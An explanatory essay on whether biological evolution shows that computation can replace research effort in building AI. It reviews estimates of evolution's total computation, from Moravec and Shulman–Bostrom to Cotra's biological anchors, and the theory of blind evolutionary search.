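# Biological evolution as evidence on how far computation can replace research effort

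## The argument from evolution and the question it is meant to answer

The evolutionary argument is a family of arguments about how hard it would be to build human-level artificial intelligence (AI). They all start from the fact that natural selection produced the human brain without anyone planning it. Roboticists, philosophers and forecasters have drawn different conclusions from that fact since the 1970s. Some conclude only that human-level AI is possible. Others think that enough computation could produce it with very little help from researchers, and they use the history of life to estimate how much computation that would take.

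### Search without foresight

When a bacterium divides, it copies its DNA and occasionally makes an error. Most errors do nothing or do harm, but a few let the cell grow slightly faster. The descendants of such a cell become a larger share of the population, so the next useful error is more likely to occur in a cell that already carries the earlier one. Errors do not happen because they would be useful, and a change that would help only in combination with a future change has no advantage until that future change occurs.

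Computer scientists describe this as a search. A trial is one candidate that is produced and tested. The evaluator is whatever scores the candidate. In nature it is survival and reproduction, and in engineering it is a test or benchmark, also called a fitness function. The search space is every candidate the search could in principle reach, such as all the DNA sequences that copying errors could eventually produce. A search is blind if its variations arise without foresight of which will work, even if the selection that follows is very strict. A search works by cumulative selection if it keeps each small improvement and varies it further, instead of generating every candidate from scratch.

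AI research also consists largely of trying things and keeping what works. For example, a researcher who suspects that a change to a training method will make a language model learn faster writes the code, trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares their scores. Cognitive labour is the thinking needed to choose, design and interpret such trials, whether people or AI systems do it. Research compute is the computation used in the experiments. It excludes computation used to serve a company's customers or to run AI systems that act as researchers. The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s means operations per second. The amounts vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

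In these terms, evolution ran an enormous number of trials against a demanding evaluator, with cognitive labour close to zero.

### Two directions of substitution

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes AI research in the usual way, as a process with two inputs, cognitive labour and research compute. The question is whether much more of one can make up for having little of the other. If it can, economists call the inputs substitutes. If the inputs are complements, a fixed supply of one limits what any amount of the other can achieve, just as a bakery with one oven gains little from hiring a fiftieth baker.

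People often conflate two questions about whether compute and thinking can replace each other. The first is whether vast compute can make up for very little thinking, as it did in evolution. The second is whether vast amounts of thinking can make up for fixed compute. Debates about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software while the hardware stays the same, are about the second question. Tom Davidson, one of the main writers on that scenario, set out the sceptic's case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). The sceptic argues that machine learning is an empirical field, so nobody knows what works until they run the experiment, and that past some point adding more brilliant AI researchers makes no difference if they have to share the same machines.

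In extreme enough quantities, research effort and compute can each replace the other. Davidson gives an example that he thinks comes from Ryan Greenblatt, another writer on AI forecasting, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers run an experiment with no research compute by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. A commenter under the post imagines the opposite case, a computer that finishes any experiment smaller than 10^100 FLOP in under a nanosecond, and suggests that its owner could have superintelligence at once by simulating a huge evolutionary process. Both writers know that these are fantasies, but the examples lead to the more useful question of how well thinking and compute can replace each other at quantities somebody might actually have, and the answer may differ depending on which is replacing which.

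### Moravec and the weak engine

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (May 1976). He surveyed animals that had evolved intelligence independently. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and camera-like eyes on a branch that split from the vertebrates very early in the history of animals. Crows and ravens also evolved intelligence separately, since their last common ancestor with humans was a reptile that lived some 300 million years ago. Moravec described a film in which an octopus, unable to get at a lobster in a corked fishbowl, retreats several times to its lair, then wraps three tentacles round the bowl and one round the cork, and pulls. He reasoned that if intelligence has arisen several times, building it need not be as difficult as people assume. He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown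 to be possible long before people managed it.

Moravec also used the comparison with flight to argue that AI needed more computing power. Flying is miserably difficult with a weak engine, but "with enough power anything will fly," he wrote, even a shingle. People also learn to refine wings faster once they have some bad aeroplanes to learn from. Moravec thought that AI researchers lacked the computing power to run crude methods, so they spent human effort looking for clever methods that needed less computation, with no evidence that such methods existed. He put the shortfall at a factor of about a million and thought that electronics could close it in a decade. Researchers could then run competing schemes against one another and let the machines do more of the labour.

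He also explained how trial and error can work even though the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a device has 30 parts and each could be any of ten kinds, there are 10^30 designs, far too many to test. But if it is built in ten stages of three parts each, and each sub-assembly is settled before the next is started, each stage has 1,000 options and the whole job takes at most 10,000 tests. The result will probably be bulkier and less efficient than the best possible design, and the method depends on an evaluator that can tell a good sub-assembly from a bad one before the rest of the device exists. Moravec thought that evolution had worked this way, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs.

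*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a reply from the same month, in a computer file with the initials JMC (presumably McCarthy's). It expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, and calls Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions were known for most AI problems "simply false". Its best objection uses Moravec's own numbers. If speed were the only thing missing, an existing computer could do the same work slowly. By Moravec's estimates, it would need 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to fully process one picture of a million pixels, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. So anyone who had a brute-force solution to vision could have shown it working on a single picture in 1976.

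This is a strong point, and it applies well beyond vision. Compute is useless until somebody has a procedure to run and a way to score the results. The same writer still granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted. The disagreement went on for years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled McCarthy's position that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec's own later writing put more emphasis on hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he estimated that the information-handling capacity of computers was growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems had grown during human evolution. This comparison of capacities leaves open how anyone would find the programs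 to use that capacity, which was the objection raised in 1976.

### Chalmers, and the two forms of the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the shortest form of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010): evolution produced human-level intelligence, so people can probably do so within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Evolution had no prior intelligence or forethought, and people have both, so he expects them to be much faster. He grants that the argument could fail if evolution needed a history too complicated for anyone to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck, but he still thinks it makes at least a prima facie case.

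In the same paper, Chalmers calls software the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he distrusts forecasts that extrapolate hardware trends. So one can accept that evolution shows AI is possible and still reject the idea that more compute will produce it. Chalmers sees evolution's lack of intelligence as a handicap that human thinkers will not share. Someone who wants to show that compute can replace thinking has to see it instead as evidence of how little thinking the job required.

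Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pulled these readings apart. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments that share their opening. They call one of them the argument from problem difficulty. In paraphrase it runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
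3. If the task was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Hence engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

In the "non-hard" case, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the hard case, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so perhaps one planet with life in 10^1000 produces such intelligence. Observers on that one planet would see, just as we do, that evolution had produced intelligence on their own planet, so step 2 does not simply follow from step 1. Shulman and Bostrom devote most of their paper to this selection effect.

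Step 3 has its own weakness. It compares blind search with human ingenuity, but the history of life contains no information about how ingenious AI researchers are. Confidence in their ingenuity has to come from another source. Someone with enough of that confidence would not need the evidence from evolution, because they could expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search.

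The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps steps 1 and 2 and replaces the rest with the premise that computers will soon be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match, within a human timescale, the cumulative optimisation that natural selection supplied over our evolutionary past. A genetic algorithm holds a population of candidate solutions, varies them at random, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the best. If the premise is true, people could use these programs to obtain comparable results, including human-level intelligence. The argument assumes nothing about human brilliance, so it is the version that bears directly on whether computation can replace research effort.

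Shulman and Bostrom concluded that simply simulating the nervous systems that evolved would remain out of reach even after another century of steady hardware improvement, and that the argument therefore depends on searching more cleverly than nature did. They name several ways to reduce the computation. Engineers have electricity and need not evolve a cell's energy supply. They can select for intelligence directly, whereas much of natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. They can also avoid mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say they cannot tell whether such measures might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. But every one of these measures depends on somebody who understands the problem well enough to design a better evaluator or better variations, so making the computation feasible requires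 some of the cognitive labour that evolution did without.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) draws a conclusion similar to Moravec's from the history of AI, without mentioning biological evolution. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of growing computation have beaten methods that rely on what people know about the problem. His examples include the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did far more computation beat methods built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton says that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to keep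 improving as computation grows.

This history is evidence against McCarthy's view that 1970s computers were enough, but weaker evidence that compute replaces researchers. Sutton wants people to build AI systems with methods that can make discoveries, rather than build in their own discoveries. People still had to invent those methods, and he doesn't count the researchers or failed attempts behind them.

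### Davidson's remark

Evolution came up in 2025 in the dispute over a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that once AI systems do AI research, their feedback on their own development could overcome diminishing returns. Nine days later, Davidson published a post on compute bottlenecks, which he considered the best objection. A commenter asked him to imagine an AI company with OpenAI's resources but much slower and weaker researchers. If that company would lag far behind, the commenter argued, then much faster and better researchers should pull far ahead.

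Davidson replied that a believer in bottlenecks could argue that researchers that slow could not write enough code to use the machines they already had, so extra compute would be worthless to them, but he found this implausible. He said slow researchers could still use more compute, for instance to search automatically over many network designs or to run all their experiments at large scale. He added that evolution involved minimal cognitive labour, and having lots of compute to "just try stuff out" still helped.

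The argument from evolution is one sentence in a comment thread, and he did not present it as a proof. He called the slow-researcher case probably the strongest argument against the version of the bottleneck view under discussion, but not a devastating one. Evolution shows that compute can make up for missing thought, but the dispute is over whether thought can make up for missing compute. Applying the evolution example to that question requires assuming that the two inputs behave alike, as they do in the standard economic formula that both sides were using. A comment in the same discussion sketches a model where they differ, in which more compute always speeds research up but the gain from more labour levels off at some cap. Under that model, evolution would still have succeeded, but a laboratory with a fixed stock of machines would hit a ceiling.

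The dispute is still open. In September 2026 the research organisation Forethought, which had also published Davidson's post, addressed a different objection, that AI progress will run short of data. Its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages will slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. It makes an exception for algorithmic improvements that help only when companies also train larger models. Forethought concedes that if much of past progress came from such improvements, the resulting shortage of compute "could very plausibly block" the explosion.

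### What the argument needs

Using evolution as evidence here requires four things. The first is an estimate of the computation that evolution used, such as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's figure of about 10^41 FLOP, because "enough compute" means little without a number. The second is an account of what blind search can find and how much computation it takes, since a process that reached brains by small steps may be useless where no small steps exist. The third is some reason to think that the success on Earth was not a fluke. The fourth is a close enough resemblance between evolution and AI research for the lesson to carry over. This resemblance is far from obvious, because AI researchers have to design an evaluator, pay for trials and meet deadlines, none of which applied to evolution.

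## How much computation evolution used

An estimate of evolution's computation can refer either to the computation that animals did on the way to human intelligence or to the computation people would need to get the same result by running something like evolution on computers. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, note that critics rarely say which they mean. The second could be many orders of magnitude larger or smaller than the first, because a simulation has to compute things that nature supplied, but can skip work that was wasted in nature.

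### Cotra's 10^41

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when anyone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She needed to know how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several quantities from biology that might be of a similar size, and called them anchors. The smallest is the computation that one human brain does between birth and its most productive years, about 10^24 FLOP, and the largest is the evolution anchor. Another group of anchors starts from a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She estimated that training one would take between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did.

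Cotra estimates that animals performed about 10^41 FLOP over the course of evolution, a figure she gets by multiplying three rough numbers. Animals have had nervous systems for between 600 million and a billion years, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. She assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any moment, and that the average one performed about 10^4 FLOP/s, her estimate for a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons. All animals together therefore performed 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP every second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

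A comparison with human brains supports using nematodes to represent the whole animal kingdom. If a human brain does about 10^15 FLOP/s, the seven billion people alive in 2020 together did about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes. Shulman and Bostrom put the population before agriculture at fewer than ten million. Those people's brains would have done about a thousandth as much computation as the nematodes, so human brains added a negligible amount for nearly all of the period.

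The figure of 10^4 FLOP/s is much less certain. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's estimate works out to about 30 FLOP/s per neuron. Nobody knows whether that is right, for worms or for people. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that published estimates for the human brain range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight in her final average. She expected the computation required to fall after 2020 as researchers found more efficient algorithms, and her spreadsheet has separate efficiency settings for each anchor. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the forecast, she expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, which would cut the computation needed tenfold roughly every nine years. The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's own figure is 10^41.

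### Counting neurons instead of animals

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate eight years earlier, starting from neurons. They reasoned that evolutionary algorithms usually use far more computation to score candidates than to produce them. To score a candidate's intelligence, a program would probably have to simulate the candidate's brain developing, learning and thinking. So they needed to estimate how many neurons such a program would have to simulate.

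One estimate of the number of neurons in all animals assumes 10^19 insects, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly. This is probably high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. The total for insects is 10^24 neurons, which is multiplied by ten to include all other animals, giving 10^25. The computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second depends on the model. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need three or four orders of magnitude more than Hodgkin–Huxley, and models that treat whole groups of neurons as a unit need two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple model.

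Finally, they assumed the simulation must cover a billion years of evolution in one year, which multiplies the required speed by 10^9. They estimated that this would take a computer capable of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Over a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, that computer would perform between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, which is the range to compare with Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

The bottom of that range appears to be a mistake. Their lowest estimate for simulating a neuron is about 1 FLOP/s, so simulating 10^25 neurons at 10^9 times real speed would take 10^34 FLOP/s, not 10^31. The higher figure also fits better with their claim that even another century of Moore's law (the long-running growth in computing power) would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16 FLOP/s. At their rate of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century would add 15 orders of magnitude,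 just enough to reach 10^31. With the correction, their lowest total becomes 3 × 10^41 FLOP, three times Cotra's figure.

Almost all of the remaining spread of ten orders of magnitude comes from how much computation each neuron is assumed to need. Estimates of the number of neurons differ much less. Cotra's worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, thirty times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom's total. If a fair test of intelligence needed Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, the computation would come to about 4 × 10^47 FLOP. Whether it does need them is a question for neuroscience, because the history of life provides no evidence either way.

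### The free environment

The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that Cotra's figure is too low, possibly by a great deal, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. What a brain does depends on what it sees and feels. Real animals evolved in an existing world, but a simulation of evolution would have to compute that world as well as the brains, just as a program that learns to play Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player.

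Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the computation needed to simulate two of the worlds that Sempere had suggested. The hardware needed to play the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer that simulates the Earth's atmosphere performs about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Running them for the whole period would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft or 4 × 10^29 FLOP for the atmosphere, which is negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP. But this is a weak test, because a single copy of Minecraft could not simulate the surroundings, food and predators of 10^21 animals.

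A better defence of the anchor starts with a reasonable compute budget and works out how detailed a simulation it allows. Suppose we use 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s to simulate the world, a bit under half of what Cotra allots to brains. The total stays at about 10^41 FLOP. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each 10-metre by 10-metre square gets nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, which an ordinary graphics card can provide. That is enough for quite detailed physics. The simulation could also use a smaller planet, or concentrate its computing power where the animals are.

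The budget looks much less adequate when divided among animals, since it leaves each nematode only 4,000 FLOP/s for its surroundings. If every nematode needed 10^11 FLOP/s of its own, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP. Simulating the world in squares is also difficult in practice, because wind, water and animals move between them, and a world full of interacting creatures is hard to divide among many machines. There is also no particular reason to expect the computation needed to simulate physics to fall as quickly as the computation needed for learning algorithms.

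Cotra expects environments to need much less computation than the models that learn in them. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence would probably look nothing like nature. It could be an abstract world of theorems or simple games, designed to reward reasoning rather than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They reject the option of avoiding the computation for a simulated environment by giving the evolving creatures robot bodies in the real world, because evolution would then run at its natural speed and might take millions of years.

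This is plausible, but it changes the question from how much computation evolution used to how little it could have needed. Ahuja and Schmidt set out to extend Sempere's objection and spent about 15 hours trying to describe the least detailed world that could still produce intelligence. They gave up, partly because each simplification, such as shrinking the planet and its population, was a guess.

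A few more orders of magnitude would change little for the many people who treat 10^41 as a loose ceiling. They would matter more to someone who hopes to rerun evolution as soon as hardware allows, because at Shulman and Bostrom's rate of hardware progress, six more orders of magnitude would mean waiting another 40 years.

### Bodies, development and microbes

According to Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, a rerun of evolution would need bodies as well as neurons and an environment, or at least senses and limbs through which a brain could affect the world and have its fitness tested. It would also need a space of possible brains as rich as the one evolution explored, and Lin doubts that anyone knows how to specify that space. She did not estimate how much computation either would require.

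A neuron count also leaves out computation elsewhere in the body. Cells regulate their genes, repair damage and fight infections, and animals with little or no brain solve fairly hard problems this way. A developing embryo builds a brain from a genome far too small to list the brain's connections. Counting only the computation done by finished brains omits the computation evolution used to produce that developmental process.

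Shulman and Bostrom cite two views on whether evolution before neurons matters. Shane Legg argued that the key insights for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, in which case an engineer can ignore the first three billion years of life. Eric Baum argued that evolution did some of the important work before neurons appeared, since the organisation of the genome is itself a valuable way to represent candidates for an evolutionary search.

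How much this omission matters depends on what counts as computation. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other simple cells are alive today. Nobody has a good reason to assign them any particular rate of computation, but if a population of that size had performed one FLOP per second per cell for three billion years, microbes would add about 5 × 10^47 FLOP, and the animals' contribution would be negligible by comparison.

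A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose proposed simulating evolution molecule by molecule, which he estimated would take 10^60 FLOP. He multiplied 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, then by 10^6 to account for other life and the environment, and assumed 1 FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of 10^6 is arbitrary, that 1 FLOP per second is far too little to simulate an atom, and that arguably not every atom in every human body mattered for the development of intelligence.

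### A limit from sunlight

Ege Erdil argued from physics that the sunlight the Earth absorbs should limit how much computation evolution could have done, because computation takes energy and nearly all the energy available to life comes from the sun. Ahuja and Schmidt set out his calculation.

The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, gives the least energy that it takes to erase one bit of information, and this minimum is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin, the temperature of deep space, it is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. Dividing one by the other gives roughly 10^47 bit erasures a year. Erdil then made four deductions:

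- two to three orders of magnitude, because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures;
- four to five, because real physical systems work far above the minimum energy;
- two to three, because most sunlight never goes into anything that drives evolution;
- two, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin and not 3.

These add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

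Only part of this figure is a true bound. The sunlight, Landauer's principle and the temperature are well established, and on their own they allow about 10^54 bit erasures in a billion years, or 10^51 to 10^52 FLOP. The other six to eight orders of magnitude come from estimates of how inefficient life is. The figure also applies only to what happened in nature. As Ahuja and Schmidt note, simulating a process can take more energy than the process did, so a computer simulation of evolution might need more than the Earth's whole energy budget.

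They tried to tighten the limit by replacing Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of a human being, assuming that a joule used by a person yields more computation than the average joule of sunlight. One version divides the food energy a person uses by the brain's FLOP/s and gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP. The other uses only the brain's energy consumption and gives 6 × 10^40. Their best guesses are lower, at 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

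The upper limits come from an independent method and are close to Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP, but it is hard to see how they were derived. A brain uses about 20 watts, so if it does 10^15 FLOP/s, it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. Over a billion years the Earth absorbed about 4 × 10^33 joules. Converting all of it at the brain's rate gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude above Ahuja and Schmidt's result. Their spreadsheet either includes large further deductions or contains an error. They acknowledge that converting energy to FLOP in this way might be fundamentally flawed. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the agreement with Cotra's figure should carry little weight.

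### What evolution wasted

The omissions so far all suggest that 10^41 is too low an estimate of the computation needed to rerun evolution. But a rerun aimed at intelligence might need less, because evolution did not select specifically for it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so a cleverer animal may well leave fewer descendants. In a very dangerous environment, most animals die before they can use what they learn. Where selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays any later improvement that depends on it.

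Evolution can also get stuck on a design that no small change would improve. An engineer would notice this and could change how widely the search explores or set tests that gradually get harder. Similar mutations also tend to have similar effects, so an engineer could skip many tests that evolution repeated. Cotra adds that the size of an animal population depends on the available food and space, and that populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test, since a clever animal can still be struck by lightning, and people could design tests that measure the wanted abilities with less noise.

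Shulman and Bostrom admit that all this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of five would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, which is still enormous. A saving of ten would leave 10^31, about the same as her lowest estimate for training a brain-sized neural network. A saving of 25 would leave 10^16, which a single modern graphics card can do in minutes. The estimate itself does not rule out this last result, even though it is absurd.

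So 10^41 is a strict upper bound only if people can search at least as efficiently as natural selection and don't need computation for anything that Cotra left out. She says the anchor should leave substantial room for the possibility that more computation is needed, although she doubts that it is. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the estimate was more likely to be too high. He cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are an inefficient way to train anything.

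### Against the largest training runs

OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, but Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the research organisation Epoch. By Cotra's figures, the world's animals performed that much computation in about two seconds. The table compares each total with the GPT-4 estimate.

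| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP | Orders of magnitude above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper limits | Sunlight, at human efficiency | 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 | 15 |
| Cotra | Nervous systems, at nematode level | 10^41 | 16 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, as printed | Neurons, at several levels of detail | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 | 13 to 26 |
| The same, low end corrected | Neurons, at several levels of detail | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 16 to 26 |
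| Erdil | Sunlight, with deductions for waste | 10^45 | 20 |
| Meandering Moose | Every atom | 10^60 | 35 |

Companies have trained larger models since then. Astral Codex Ten puts the growth in physical training compute at about 3.6 times a year. If the largest runs had grown at that rate from GPT-4's release until autumn 2026, they would now use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. This figure is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any actual model, and it is still about 14 orders of magnitude below Cotra's.

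Ahuja and Schmidt found this gap hard to take seriously. Anyone applying the anchor naively would expect GPT-4 to be able to do nothing, because evolution produces nothing in a couple of seconds. Yet GPT-4 could write essays and computer programs. Whatever human-level AI requires, people have found ways to get useful abilities with far less computation than evolution used.

The comparison makes the engineers look more efficient than they were, though. Cotra counts the whole search, including every animal that left no descendants. The figure for GPT-4 covers one successful training run and none of the experiments, failed models and earlier systems from which OpenAI learned how to do it. A fair total would include those, although they could hardly close a gap of 16 orders of magnitude. GPT-4 also learned from text that people had written, so it started with a great deal that human brains, themselves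 a product of evolution, had already worked out.

### How the forecast fared

Cotra's forecast put the most likely arrival of transformative AI in the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to about 2040, and Astral Codex Ten describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Nobody can judge the date's accuracy until transformative AI arrives, but the growth rates behind the forecast can already be checked.

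The important factor is the growth of effective compute. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same level of ability with less training compute. A method that needs a third as much compute has a compute efficiency gain of three, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain. Cotra projected effective compute forwards until it met the requirement set by her anchors.

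In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in a later model by Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's, with those Epoch had measured since 2020. Astral Codex Ten applies most of the results to Cotra too. The forecasts predicted that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times. They were fairly accurate on spending and the price of hardware. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow 1.3 times a year but which grew about 3 times. On these figures, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. The retrospective also gives 3.6 as the observed growth in physical compute alone, so the forecast figure may be less exact than it looks.

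Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that matching AlexNet was by then an easy task with few improvements left to find, and that progress is much faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do.

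More recent estimates agree that Cotra's rate was too low, but they differ on the correct rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. In these, the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every 6 to 8 months, an improvement of about 3 to 4 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of ability falls after some model has reached it, and includes the further training that developers do after the main run. Developers who are catching up may be able to learn from the models that got there first, so the leaders themselves may advance at a different rate.

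None of this tests the 10^41 estimate of evolution's computation. Astral Codex Ten notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if you keep only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days. Cotra could have used 10^38 or 10^45 for evolution, and her forecast could still have been wrong mainly because of algorithms.

The error is more relevant to whether research can replace raw search. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.3 a year, they alone would take over 120 years to make up 14 orders of magnitude. At a factor of 3 a year, they would take about 29 years, though nobody knows whether that pace could last that long. On its face, the faster rate means research is replacing computation much faster than a careful forecaster expected in 2020.

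But the measurements show only that each unit of training compute went further. They don't show what resources researchers needed to find the improvements, and the compute available to researchers was also growing over the same years. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an argument by Carl Shulman that software progress has mostly followed hardware progress, because researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of compute fairly soon after they get it. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the history of such advances and ran some small tests. They found that researchers could not simply work out the largest improvements on small models and then scale them up, and had needed large amounts of compute to develop them and confirm that they worked.

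## What theory says blind search can find, and at what cost

Evolution ran an enormous number of trials, but whether a search succeeds also depends heavily on how the evaluator scores candidates. A search can succeed in surprisingly few trials if partly right candidates score better than wrong ones, but no realistic number of trials is enough if both score the same.

### A hundred unknown bits

Suppose a program has to find a particular string of 100 zeros and ones. If it guesses whole strings at random, each guess has one chance in 2^100 of being right, so it needs about 10^30 guesses on average. At a billion guesses a second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

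Now suppose the evaluator reports how many bits are right. The simplest program that uses cumulative selection keeps one string, its best so far. It copies that string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1 in 100, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. Computer scientists call this the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, because one parent produces one child at a time.

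*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) contains a short proof that this is fast. If 50 bits are still wrong, flipping any one of them would help, and the chance that a copy flips exactly one of them and nothing else is about 50 in 270, or nearly one in five. That chance falls as fewer errors remain, reaching 1 in 270 when only one is left. Adding up the waiting times gives roughly e·n·ln n trials for a string of n bits, where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm, or about 1,250 trials for 100 bits. A more exact formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives about 1,070, and a quarter of those trials go to fixing the last wrong bit.

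According to *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011), the time still grows only as n ln n when bits add different amounts to the score, even if one bit is worth more than all the lesser ones combined.

### When partial solutions score nothing

If the evaluator rewards only the complete string, the advantage disappears. No copy scores worse than its parent until the program finds the target, so the program accepts every copy and the string changes at random. The search then needs at least about as many trials as guessing.

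Real problems mostly lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the score for a 100-bit string rises only when a whole block of bits is right, and the program guesses at one block until that happens before it moves to the next. Ten blocks of ten bits take about 10,000 trials, the same total as in Moravec's example of a device built in stages. Five blocks of twenty bits take about five million, and two blocks of fifty take about 2 × 10^15. The number of trials depends mainly on the longest run of bits the program must get right before the score rises.

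*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) models blind search for a working gene, treating the gene as a string of the four DNA letters. A sequence works if it differs from some ideal sequence in no more than a given fraction of its positions, and in the basic model all non-working sequences have the same fitness. A random sequence already matches the ideal in about a quarter of its positions. If a working gene must match in more than that, the expected time to find one grows exponentially with the gene's length. This holds even if the search starts a few steps from a working sequence, because most sequences are far from the ideal and random changes tend to carry the search toward them.

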